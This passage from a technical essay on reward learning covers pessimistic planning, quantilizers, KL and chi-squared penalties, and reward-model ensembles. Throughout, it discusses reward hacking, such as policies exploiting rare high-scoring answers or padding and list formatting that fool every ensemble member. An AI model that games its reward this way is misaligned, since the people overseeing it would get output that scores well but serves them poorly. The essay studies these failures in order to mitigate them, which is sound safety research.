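Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences on a real robot arm. Hwang and colleagues measured how far the path chosen using each learned reward fell short of the best one. Their method reduced this shortfall by 59.4% with perfect relevance marks and by 44.8% with marks from GPT-4o, compared with the reward model without marks.

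In the simulated tests, the instructions were generated from the true preferences, so the tests don't show what would happen if a person cared about the laptop but forgot to mention it. GPT-4o uses the instruction to decide which features matter, so it could mark the laptop's position as irrelevant, and training would then make the reward model less sensitive to it.

Asking a language model for the weights as well as the features is riskier. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a complete reward function, and training then added a correction learned from human or simulated preferences. The language model's function was the best of three starting rewards on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. On a simulated walking task, the language model chose the right features (forward speed, upright posture and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded the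 robot for not walking. Training was slower than with a simple reward for keeping the torso upright, because the correction first had to cancel this error.

Language models can also suggest features that a designer never listed. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task, and another interviews it about what different people might want. The models then turn the answers into code, but keep only the objectives that the system can measure from its observations. If a robot has no heat sensor, the models may identify hot floors as a danger without producing a feature for it.

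Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, instead used language models to search for reward code that explains an expert's behaviour. They tested the results on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and Android phone tasks. People can read the code and notice that a feature is missing. But the search selects code by how well it fits the expert's behaviour, so if the expert never encountered lava, a program that penalises lava will fit no better than one that doesn't.

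## When should a system assume the worst about what it does not know?

A robot still has to choose a route when demonstrations, written rewards and the state of the world all fail to show how much a feature matters. It can use the average of the possible weights, or it can be pessimistic and give the bad possibilities more influence than their probabilities alone would justify. The Lavaland planner was extremely pessimistic, since it scored each path by the sampled reward that rated it lowest, but there are milder versions.

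### Four cautious rules

In the delivery example, Route A scores −10 + 5w and Route B scores −14, where w is the unknown weight on a strange tile. Suppose the designer thinks w has a 5% chance of being −10, a 5% chance of being +10, and a 90% chance of being 0. Route A then scores −60, +40 or −10, respectively.

The worst-case rule compares the lowest score each route could get. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over a chosen worst fraction of cases. In Route A's worst tenth, half the cases score −60 and half score −10, so its CVaR is −35. A third rule subtracts k standard deviations from the expected reward, and Route A's standard deviation is 15.8. Minimax regret selects the route with the smaller maximum shortfall relative to the other. Route A falls 46 points short if the tiles are harmful, and Route B falls 54 points short if they are beneficial, so the robot picks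 Route A.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −10 | −14 | A |
| Worst case | −60 | −14 | B |
| Average of the worst tenth (CVaR) | −35 | −14 | B |
| Expected reward minus one standard deviation | −25.8 | −14 | B |
| Largest regret | 46 | 54 | A |

Two of the rules let the designer adjust the level of caution. The robot switches to Route B once k exceeds about 0.25, or once CVaR covers less than 62.5% of cases. The worst-case and regret rules have no such setting and ignore probabilities. If the chance of each extreme weight fell from 5% to one in a million, the worst-case rule would still choose B, while CVaR over the worst tenth would switch to A.

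The deviation rule has a different defect because it penalises good surprises. Suppose w is +10 with a 10% chance and otherwise 0. Route A now scores +40 or −10, so it beats Route B in every case. But its average is −5 and its standard deviation is 15, so with k = 1 the rule scores it −20 and the robot takes Route B. CVaR never prefers a route that does worse in every case.

### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

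The right amount of caution depends partly on how often the robot will face the same kind of unknown. Suppose it works in 100 buildings, each with a different kind of strange tile, and the weights are independent. If it takes Route A everywhere, its total averages −1,000. More than 99% of the time, that total will be better than the −1,400 a cautious robot would get by always taking Route B.

If all 100 buildings have the same tiles, the same weight applies to every trip. Taking Route A everywhere then has a 5% chance of totaling −6,000. An unknown weight is therefore a better reason for caution than unknown values that vary independently from case to case. The case for caution is weaker if someone would complain after the first ruined floor and the robot could learn from the complaint. It is strongest when the first mistake is irreversible, or when nobody would notice the damage until the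 robot had visited every building.

### Mud in a simulated village

Cautious rules also depend on which weights the designer considers possible. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, a person drove a simulated robot around a village, staying almost entirely on asphalt to show a preference for roads over grass. The test areas contained mud, which was absent from the demonstrations. A standard method of learning from demonstrations gave grass a weight of −0.304 and left mud at 0, so its robot preferred mud to grass.

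The risk-averse method allowed each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. The table shows the share of each test route that went through mud. The informed version started with assumptions about which terrains people prefer.

| Method | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Risk-averse, no prior preference among terrains | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk-averse, informed | 6% | 0% | 0% |

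Avoiding the mud made the route about 60% longer in the second test and changed its length much less in the others.

However, the experiment did not really test worst-case weights. The method would have given mud a weight of −2 only if its uncertainty had reached 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mud's uncertainty was at most 0.981, so the robot used an average weight. That average was negative largely because the four candidate weights average −0.5. If the designers had considered weights from −1 to 2, the same lack of evidence would have pulled mud's weight towards +0.5. In the version without prior preferences, a lower threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the worst-case rule for both mud and grass. The robot would then have been unable to tell which of the two to prefer.

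### Pessimism when learning from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how cautious a system should be after learning weights from people's choices. They assume that the reward is linear in features the system already knows. The system first fits the weights in the usual way. It then considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, and scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of them gives it. For a single outcome with features φ, this score is

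θ̂ᵀ(φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)).

Here θ̂ contains the fitted weights, v is a reference point, and f sets the overall size of the penalty. Σ measures how much each feature differed between the outcomes people compared, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. When the features vary independently, a feature that differed little in the comparisons gets a large penalty.

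Suppose the delivery robot's fitted weights are −1 for a minute and 0 for a strange tile, and the reference point is an average trip of 12 minutes with no strange tiles. Suppose also that the squared difference in time between compared trips averaged 4, and that none of those trips included strange tiles. With λ = 0.01 and f = 0.1, a one-minute difference from the reference subtracts about 0.05 points, but a one-tile difference subtracts 1. Route A then scores 2 − 5.0 = −3.0 and Route B scores −2 − 0.1 = −2.1, so the robot takes Route B.

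More comparisons on ordinary floors would not remove the penalty on strange tiles. If λ shrinks as Zhu and colleagues suggest, the penalty per minute approaches zero as comparisons accumulate. But f also depends partly on the largest weights the designer considers possible, so the penalty per tile settles at a level proportional to that limit. As with mud, caution about the unvaried feature comes from the designer's assumption.

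The choice of reference point matters here for the same reason as in Lavaland. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data, which are close to the training average that worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

There is a proven limit on how far the cautious policy can fall short of the best one. This limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, and it grows when the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's outcomes poorly. If the best route uses a rubber track that never appeared in training, the limit is so large that it guarantees little. The same result holds for any other policy in place of the best one, so the robot will still do nearly as well as any route that the comparisons cover well.

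Without pessimism, a system can choose badly even when the data cover the best option. If an option appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance, the usual fit can give it an extremely high score. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options in which choosing by the fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best option, however many comparisons there are. With the pessimistic method, this gap approaches zero as comparisons increase.

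### Events that have never happened

These methods need a list of features. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that considers whole models of the world, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent keeps the most probable models, just enough of them to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models and chooses the plan for which that figure is highest. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might get much more reward than the pessimistic plan would.

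"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened. The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward from then on. No observation made before the event can favour one model over the other, just as comparisons on ordinary floors can't show how much weight a reward model should give to strange tiles. A cautious enough agent keeps considering the second model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks its mentor.

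The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − share of belief covered) / (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, an agent that covers 99.995% of its belief has at most a 5% chance of causing the event. For an agent that covers only 95%, the formula gives 50, which guarantees nothing. And w would normally be far smaller than 0.1, although Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period of watching the mentor first could raise it.

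This kind of caution could protect a feature that the reward leaves out. The agent would avoid crossing wet varnish because it has never done so, even if its reward does not account for varnish. It would also avoid good events that have never happened before. But this caution does not protect against harm that has a precedent, such as another small drop in the diversity of a news feed.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent's own plans eventually earn at least as much as its mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help falls towards zero. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, and so earns more than the mentor. The proofs require the true model to be among the candidates, and the agent takes too much computation to build except in very simple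 settings, so practical systems could at best approximate it.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A more practical precaution is to stay near behaviour that has already turned out acceptably. Developers do this when they penalise a language model for moving away from its starting policy. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near the answers that the training data cover. The penalty lowers the score of any answer that the starting model would almost never write, whatever is wrong with it, so developers don't have to list the features that matter.

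In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit called a quantilizer. It ranks the starting policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of that policy's behaviour, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was, so the expected harm can't grow more than tenfold.

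Cross and colleagues give an example of why this might help. An agent controls two railway switches, and its proxy correctly values three of the four possible settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. An agent that maximises this proxy always causes a crash. If a human signaller would choose that setting one time in 10,000, a quantilizer that starts from the signaller's behaviour with q = 0.1 would choose it one time in 1,000. Cross and colleagues also prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, one wrongly scored outcome is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. They cite their results as a reason to limit optimisation with designs such as quantilizers.

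A tenfold increase may still be unacceptable if the original risk was high, and the increases can multiply over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes two decisions in a row with q = 0.1, it could make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty used for language models limits the average change in behaviour, so a few actions can still become much more common. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from its starting policy. Another policy with the same divergence could choose an action about 20% of the time that the starting policy chose one time in a million. The quantilizer would choose that action at most one time in 100,000.

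### When a few answers have enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how badly this weakness of the KL penalty could affect training depends on how quickly very high proxy scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as you like.

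A policy can raise its average proxy score by usually behaving as before but occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. In the table below, the starting policy's chance of exceeding a score of t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed column and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed column. The average proxy score rises by about 10 in each row.

| Score of the rare answer | How often the new policy gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
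|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can reduce the divergence almost to zero by choosing an answer with a higher score and giving it less often. If the high scores are errors in the reward model, the true reward barely changes. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward.

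The same arithmetic applies to a harm that the proxy leaves out. If the starting policy's harms are mostly small but occasionally enormous, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from it can have a very high expected harm. Optimising the proxy favours such a policy only if the harm goes with a higher proxy score, but in that case the KL penalty does little to prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of that period, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. So these models offered little opportunity for this kind of exploitation,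 though a light tail doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. Capping the reward also rules out the infinite case, but an agent could still earn the maximum by cheating.

### A stronger penalty on rare behaviour

The chi-squared divergence, χ², penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting policy's, taken over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If a policy does something half the time that the starting policy did 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 24. If the starting policy did it only 0.01% of the time, the figures are 3.9 and about 2,500. In both heavy-tailed cases in the last table, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100, so the policy couldn't escape this penalty by making the exploit rarer, though it could if the tail were heavier still.

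*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a reason for choosing this divergence. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in behaviour they are used to. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. The paper therefore describes a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward under a base policy such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

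They prove a lower limit on the result. Measuring gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Let r be 0.8 and the proxy gain be 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19. If the same proxy gain requires the policy to move further from the base policy, so that χ² is 4, the true reward could fall by 0.25. A designer can use this calculation to judge how much change a proxy of a given quality can justify.

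The penalty applies to the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy when compared action by action, but the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions alone can miss harm that accumulates in this way. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

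The table shows the median true reward in three of the five environments. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the insulin proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training method | Pandemic policy | Insulin, thousands | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
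| Proxy with no penalty | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.7 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty recovered most of the possible gain for insulin but little for pandemic policy. For the language model, the two penalties differed by less than the variation between training runs. The figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

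### Planning for every correlated reward

The newest work on correlated proxies makes the worst case explicit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, imagine an opponent who may choose any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. The robot looks for the policy that does best against the opponent's choice. For a proxy gain of g, its worst possible true gain is

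r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the previous example, the new formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.19 when χ² is 2, and −0.24 instead of −0.25 when χ² is 4. These differences are small, but the new formula also changes the strength of the penalty on the policy during training.

Liu and colleagues report that across five environments their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. That comparison favours their method because it is designed to maximise the worst case. Their policies also achieved higher average rewards, with less variation, over a large range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, and this result is more informative.

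A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The opponent can then change only the weights, and the designer can see which weights would harm the policy most. For example, the designer could learn that a delivery robot would do badly if strange tiles carried a heavy penalty, provided that tiles are among the known features.

The correlation provides little information about a feature that never varied under the base policy. A proxy that ignores strange tiles can have a correlation of 1 with the true reward if the base policy never crosses any. The guarantees therefore exclude policies that do anything the base policy never does. In Liu and colleagues' general version, the opponent can make the reward for such behaviour arbitrarily low, so the only safe choice is to avoid that behaviour completely.

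### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming the worst can rule out every action if the possible harm has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can replace the robot's proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot raises a measured feature slightly while greatly reducing an unmeasured one. Running the robot for any length of time could then do harm, so they conclude in Proposition 3 that the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

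They call this result unsatisfying and reply that a realistic optimiser doesn't destroy resources for no reason. Their "efficient" robot lowers an unmeasured feature only when this helps it raise a measured one. They prove that if the proxy contains the features with the highest current sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true reward. Raising the recommender's proxy of revenue and engagement therefore helped users until all four features were equal. The person has to change the proxy or stop the robot before that point, which requires knowing something about the features the proxy leaves out.

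Another reply is to limit which worst cases count. The navigation robot considered no weight below −2, Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, and Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least probable models. A designer has to choose each limit and can't check it against data that contain no evidence about the missing feature. If the limit is too loose, the robot does very little, and if it is too tight, it may exclude the true weight.

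Even with sensible limits, caution makes a system avoid harmless things. With a worst weight of −10, Route A's worst score is −60, so a worst-case robot would accept a detour of almost 50 minutes to avoid tiles that have only a 5% chance of being harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Keeping a system close to known behaviour also discourages improvements. A chatbot that has rarely admitted it doesn't know something is penalised as much for learning to do so as for learning an equally rare bad habit. The system also keeps the faults of a poor starting policy, since a robot that has always driven over flower beds receives no penalty for continuing.

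Pessimism about weights gives no protection when the feature is missing from the reward model. If the robot has no feature for strange tiles, Route A scores −10 under every set of weights it considers, so all the cautious rules choose A. Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour can still help if the base policy rarely used that route. But if the robot took Route A every day and someone varnished the floor overnight, these penalties would favour driving across the wet varnish.

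## Can disagreement among reward models reveal a missing feature?

The most common way to estimate uncertainty in a chatbot's reward model is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. Developers need this method because a chatbot's reward model has no named weights, whereas a designer who wants a delivery robot to be cautious can write down the weights a strange tile might have.

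The reward models in an ensemble must differ in some way, or they would all give the same scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every model the same comparisons and the same starting language model but a different random seed. The seed set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Developers can also vary the data or the starting language model.

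### Five reward models and three answers

Suppose five reward models score three answers to a question. Four give 3 points to answer X, and the fifth gives it −5. All five give 1 point to answer Y. Answer Z is long, confident and wrong, but all five give it 4 points because they overrate length.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining such scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in one of their experiments. The variance of X's scores is 10.24.

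| Rule | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1 | 4 | Z, X, Y |
| Minimum | −5 | 1 | 4 | Z, Y, X |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −3.7 | 1 | 4 | Z, Y, X |

The mean ranks X above Y, and the two cautious rules rank Y above X. This reversal improves the ranking if the fifth model is right about X and worsens it if the other four are right. All three rules rank Z first. Any rule that returns the models' shared score when they all agree will give Z 4 points and Y 1 point, so no rule of this kind can rank Y above Z.

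Taking the minimum also works only if the members share a zero point. Because training fixes only the differences between scores, one member could score every answer to some prompt 10 points higher than the others. That member's scores would then have no effect on the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls their average towards zero.

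The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

The formula describes an imagined opponent who can shift probability towards the lower scores, but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the shift and with β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus variance/(2β). X gets 0.8 with β = 10 and −3.4 with β = 1. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, though they note that the two need not match.

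X's scores don't follow a bell curve, so the variance penalty can be too large. With λ = 1, it gives X a score of −8.8, lower than any member's score, while the exact formula with the matching β of 0.5 gives −4.2. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error for five members at about 71% of the true variance.

### Two experiments from 2023

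Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model labels the data in place of people. This model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models trained on these labels had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and a standard ensemble had five members. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons because human annotators often disagree on about that share.

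The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 candidate answers per prompt. The true reward never declined as n grew with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. For the 44-million-parameter models, the final true reward with ensembles was up to about 30% higher than with the average single model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

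In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times as strong to have the same effect, which reduced performance considerably. Disagreement between the ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy was trained on the mean of models with noisy labels, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting the errors of individual members, which is the problem an ensemble can solve.

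Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people, and their reward models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with different seeds and different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

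The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on new comparisons like those in training. But in the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time when picking the best of 16 new answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summaries of Reddit posts selected by the 3-billion-parameter models above the starting policy's.

| Selection by | Win rate |
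|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The researchers then looked at what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning. Only about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list form, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers were after training with an ensemble as the reward. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could contradict the source. In each case, as with answer Z, the individual members rewarded the same change, so the ensemble did too.

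### Why the verdicts differed

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles could effectively counter overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles beat single models, so they disagree about the errors that remain.

Part of the explanation is where the labels came from. In the first experiment, one large reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so if it favoured long answers, length counted as a merit. The added label noise also didn't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas people's mistakes often do. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM* that tired or confused labellers fall back on length, bullet points and politeness. Every ensemble member trained on such labels can learn the same bias, in which case averaging across five seeds won't remove it.

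For the same reason, an evaluation can miss a feature when its judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues judged answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. They found more overoptimisation when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge instead.

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether cautious rules help. Taking the ensemble's minimum score worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the alternatives, with the plain mean usually at or near the top. Cautious rules did slightly better for their smaller models on Reddit summaries. This may be because small models and noisy labels produce more errors that differ between ensemble members, which a cautious rule can detect.

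### Averaging the models instead of their scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every answer. Ramé and colleagues instead average the models' parameters into a single reward model. If the reward were linear in its parameters, this would be the same as averaging the scores. Neural networks aren't linear in this way, and averaging two networks trained from scratch would normally produce a useless one. Averaging works when the networks start from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning then leaves their parameters close enough to combine.

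The averaged reward models differ in data order, learning rate and other training settings. In one variant, they also start from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run. A policy trained on the averaged model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the paper's proxy for human preference. Averaging more models also delayed the decline in quality.

Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorises mislabelled examples differently. Averaging the parameters weakens what is particular to each run and keeps what the runs have in common. This helps against random labelling errors, but we should expect a bias towards length to survive if it appears in every run. The averaged model also gives only one score, so developers can't use disagreement to spot a questionable answer.

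### What disagreement can detect

The delivery robot example shows when an ensemble works. Suppose five linear reward models all include the number of strange tiles as a feature, and that number never varied in training. Training then leaves each model's tile weight at its initial value. If those values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the models score Route A at −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0, and all score Route B at −14. The robot would choose Route A if it ranked routes by mean score and Route B if it ranked them by minimum score. More importantly, the designer can tell from the wide spread on Route A that the comparisons contained no evidence about something on that route.

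How much the models disagree depends on their initial values, which have nothing to do with the floor. If the designer had started every model at zero, all five would score Route A at −10, and no disagreement would warn the designer about the missing feature. Reward models built on the same language model can have this problem because they inherit the same leanings and may agree about a feature that no comparison covered.

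An unrepresented feature produces no disagreement by itself, since models without a tile count all score Route A at −10.

Disagreement among reward models is even more misleading when they all substitute the same observed feature for the missing one. In the earlier chatbot example, the true weight on length was −0.5 per hundred words, but a reward model that couldn't measure accuracy learned +0.7. Suppose five such models train on small samples and learn weights between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding 500 words of padding then raises their scores by 2.5 to 4.5 points, so even the lowest of the five scores rewards padding that should lose 2.5 points. With more data, all five weights move closer to +0.7, so the models disagree less but still wrongly reward length.

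An ensemble could still reveal that accuracy is missing if its members relied on different substitutes for it. If one model rewarded length and another rewarded the number of sources cited, they would disagree about a padded answer that cited no sources. The members need to use different features, not just put different weights on the same ones.

### Why agreement can't certify a score

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone cannot separate an answer's true quality from an error shared by every model. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error. If we add some amount to any answer's quality and subtract the same amount from every model's error, the scores stay the same. The scores of 4 for answer Z could mean a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of −2 and an error of 6 in every model. Distinguishing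 these cases requires outside evidence about quality or an added assumption about the errors.

They also show how shared errors affect disagreement. Let the errors of J models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and suppose the models share any constant offset for the prompt. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J,

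where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The table shows the result for five models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Each row adds up to 1. If the models' errors become more alike but no smaller, disagreement falls by exactly as much as the mean's error variance rises. An ensemble whose members hardly disagree may therefore be very accurate, or its members may all be wrong in the same way.

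### Do newer models still share errors?

The same correlation determines how many independent opinions an ensemble is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

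All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost certainly be right. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve, even with access to the correct answers.

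A third of the items were those that had most divided the human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the problem, though. When Kohli adjusted for it by grouping the items, it accounted for between 7% and 14% of the gap in the main test, depending on how fine the groups were. The models tested were language models answering prompts, not trained reward models, but a test on preference pairs from RewardBench gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

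Afrin and Shihab's tests used reward models to select answers, which is closer to the setting here. Four models from their collection were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test, five models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. None of the more complicated rules clearly beat the mean. The ensemble did reduce how much the selected answers were overrated. But the model that wrote the answers was tiny and solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the figures may not apply to stronger systems.

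*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on answers designed to exploit them and found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit. Its repair identifies directions in the network's internal state that are associated with these exploits, then removes the final layer's weight on those directions. On the targeted kinds of exploit, the repaired models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often. But the method needs pairs of good and exploitative answers, so someone must already have discovered the exploit.

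The finding that reward models share errors has therefore held up on newer models, and across developers as well as seeds. The later studies don't repeat Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining seeds at the scale of today's largest models. Doing so would mean paying for several complete pretraining runs.

### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

Ensembles are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that include uncertainty estimates, defines its task in these terms. People's choices can also vary for reasons that the model's features don't capture, and more comparisons of the same kind won't remove that variation.

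Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a range of scores, as in distributional preference learning. The total variance then has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

For one answer, five reward models each predict a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is 9, and none of it comes from disagreement. For another answer, the means are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and each standard deviation is 0.5. Disagreement accounts for 4 of the total variance of 4.25. More comparisons would bring the second answer's means together, but the first answer's variance would stay at 9 until somebody measured what makes people react to it so differently, such as their income or whether they checked the facts.

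A large variance within each model can therefore be a better sign of a missing feature than disagreement between models. But that variance can also arise because people are inconsistent. And if people respond to the missing feature only through a visible substitute, such as length, both the variance and the disagreement can be small.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately estimates disagreement between models and disagreement between three simulated annotators, and lowers the score for both. Lowering it for disagreement between models is ordinary pessimism, but doing so for disagreement between annotators could do harm in the college admissions example by pushing the chatbot further towards leaving out information about the Pell Grant.

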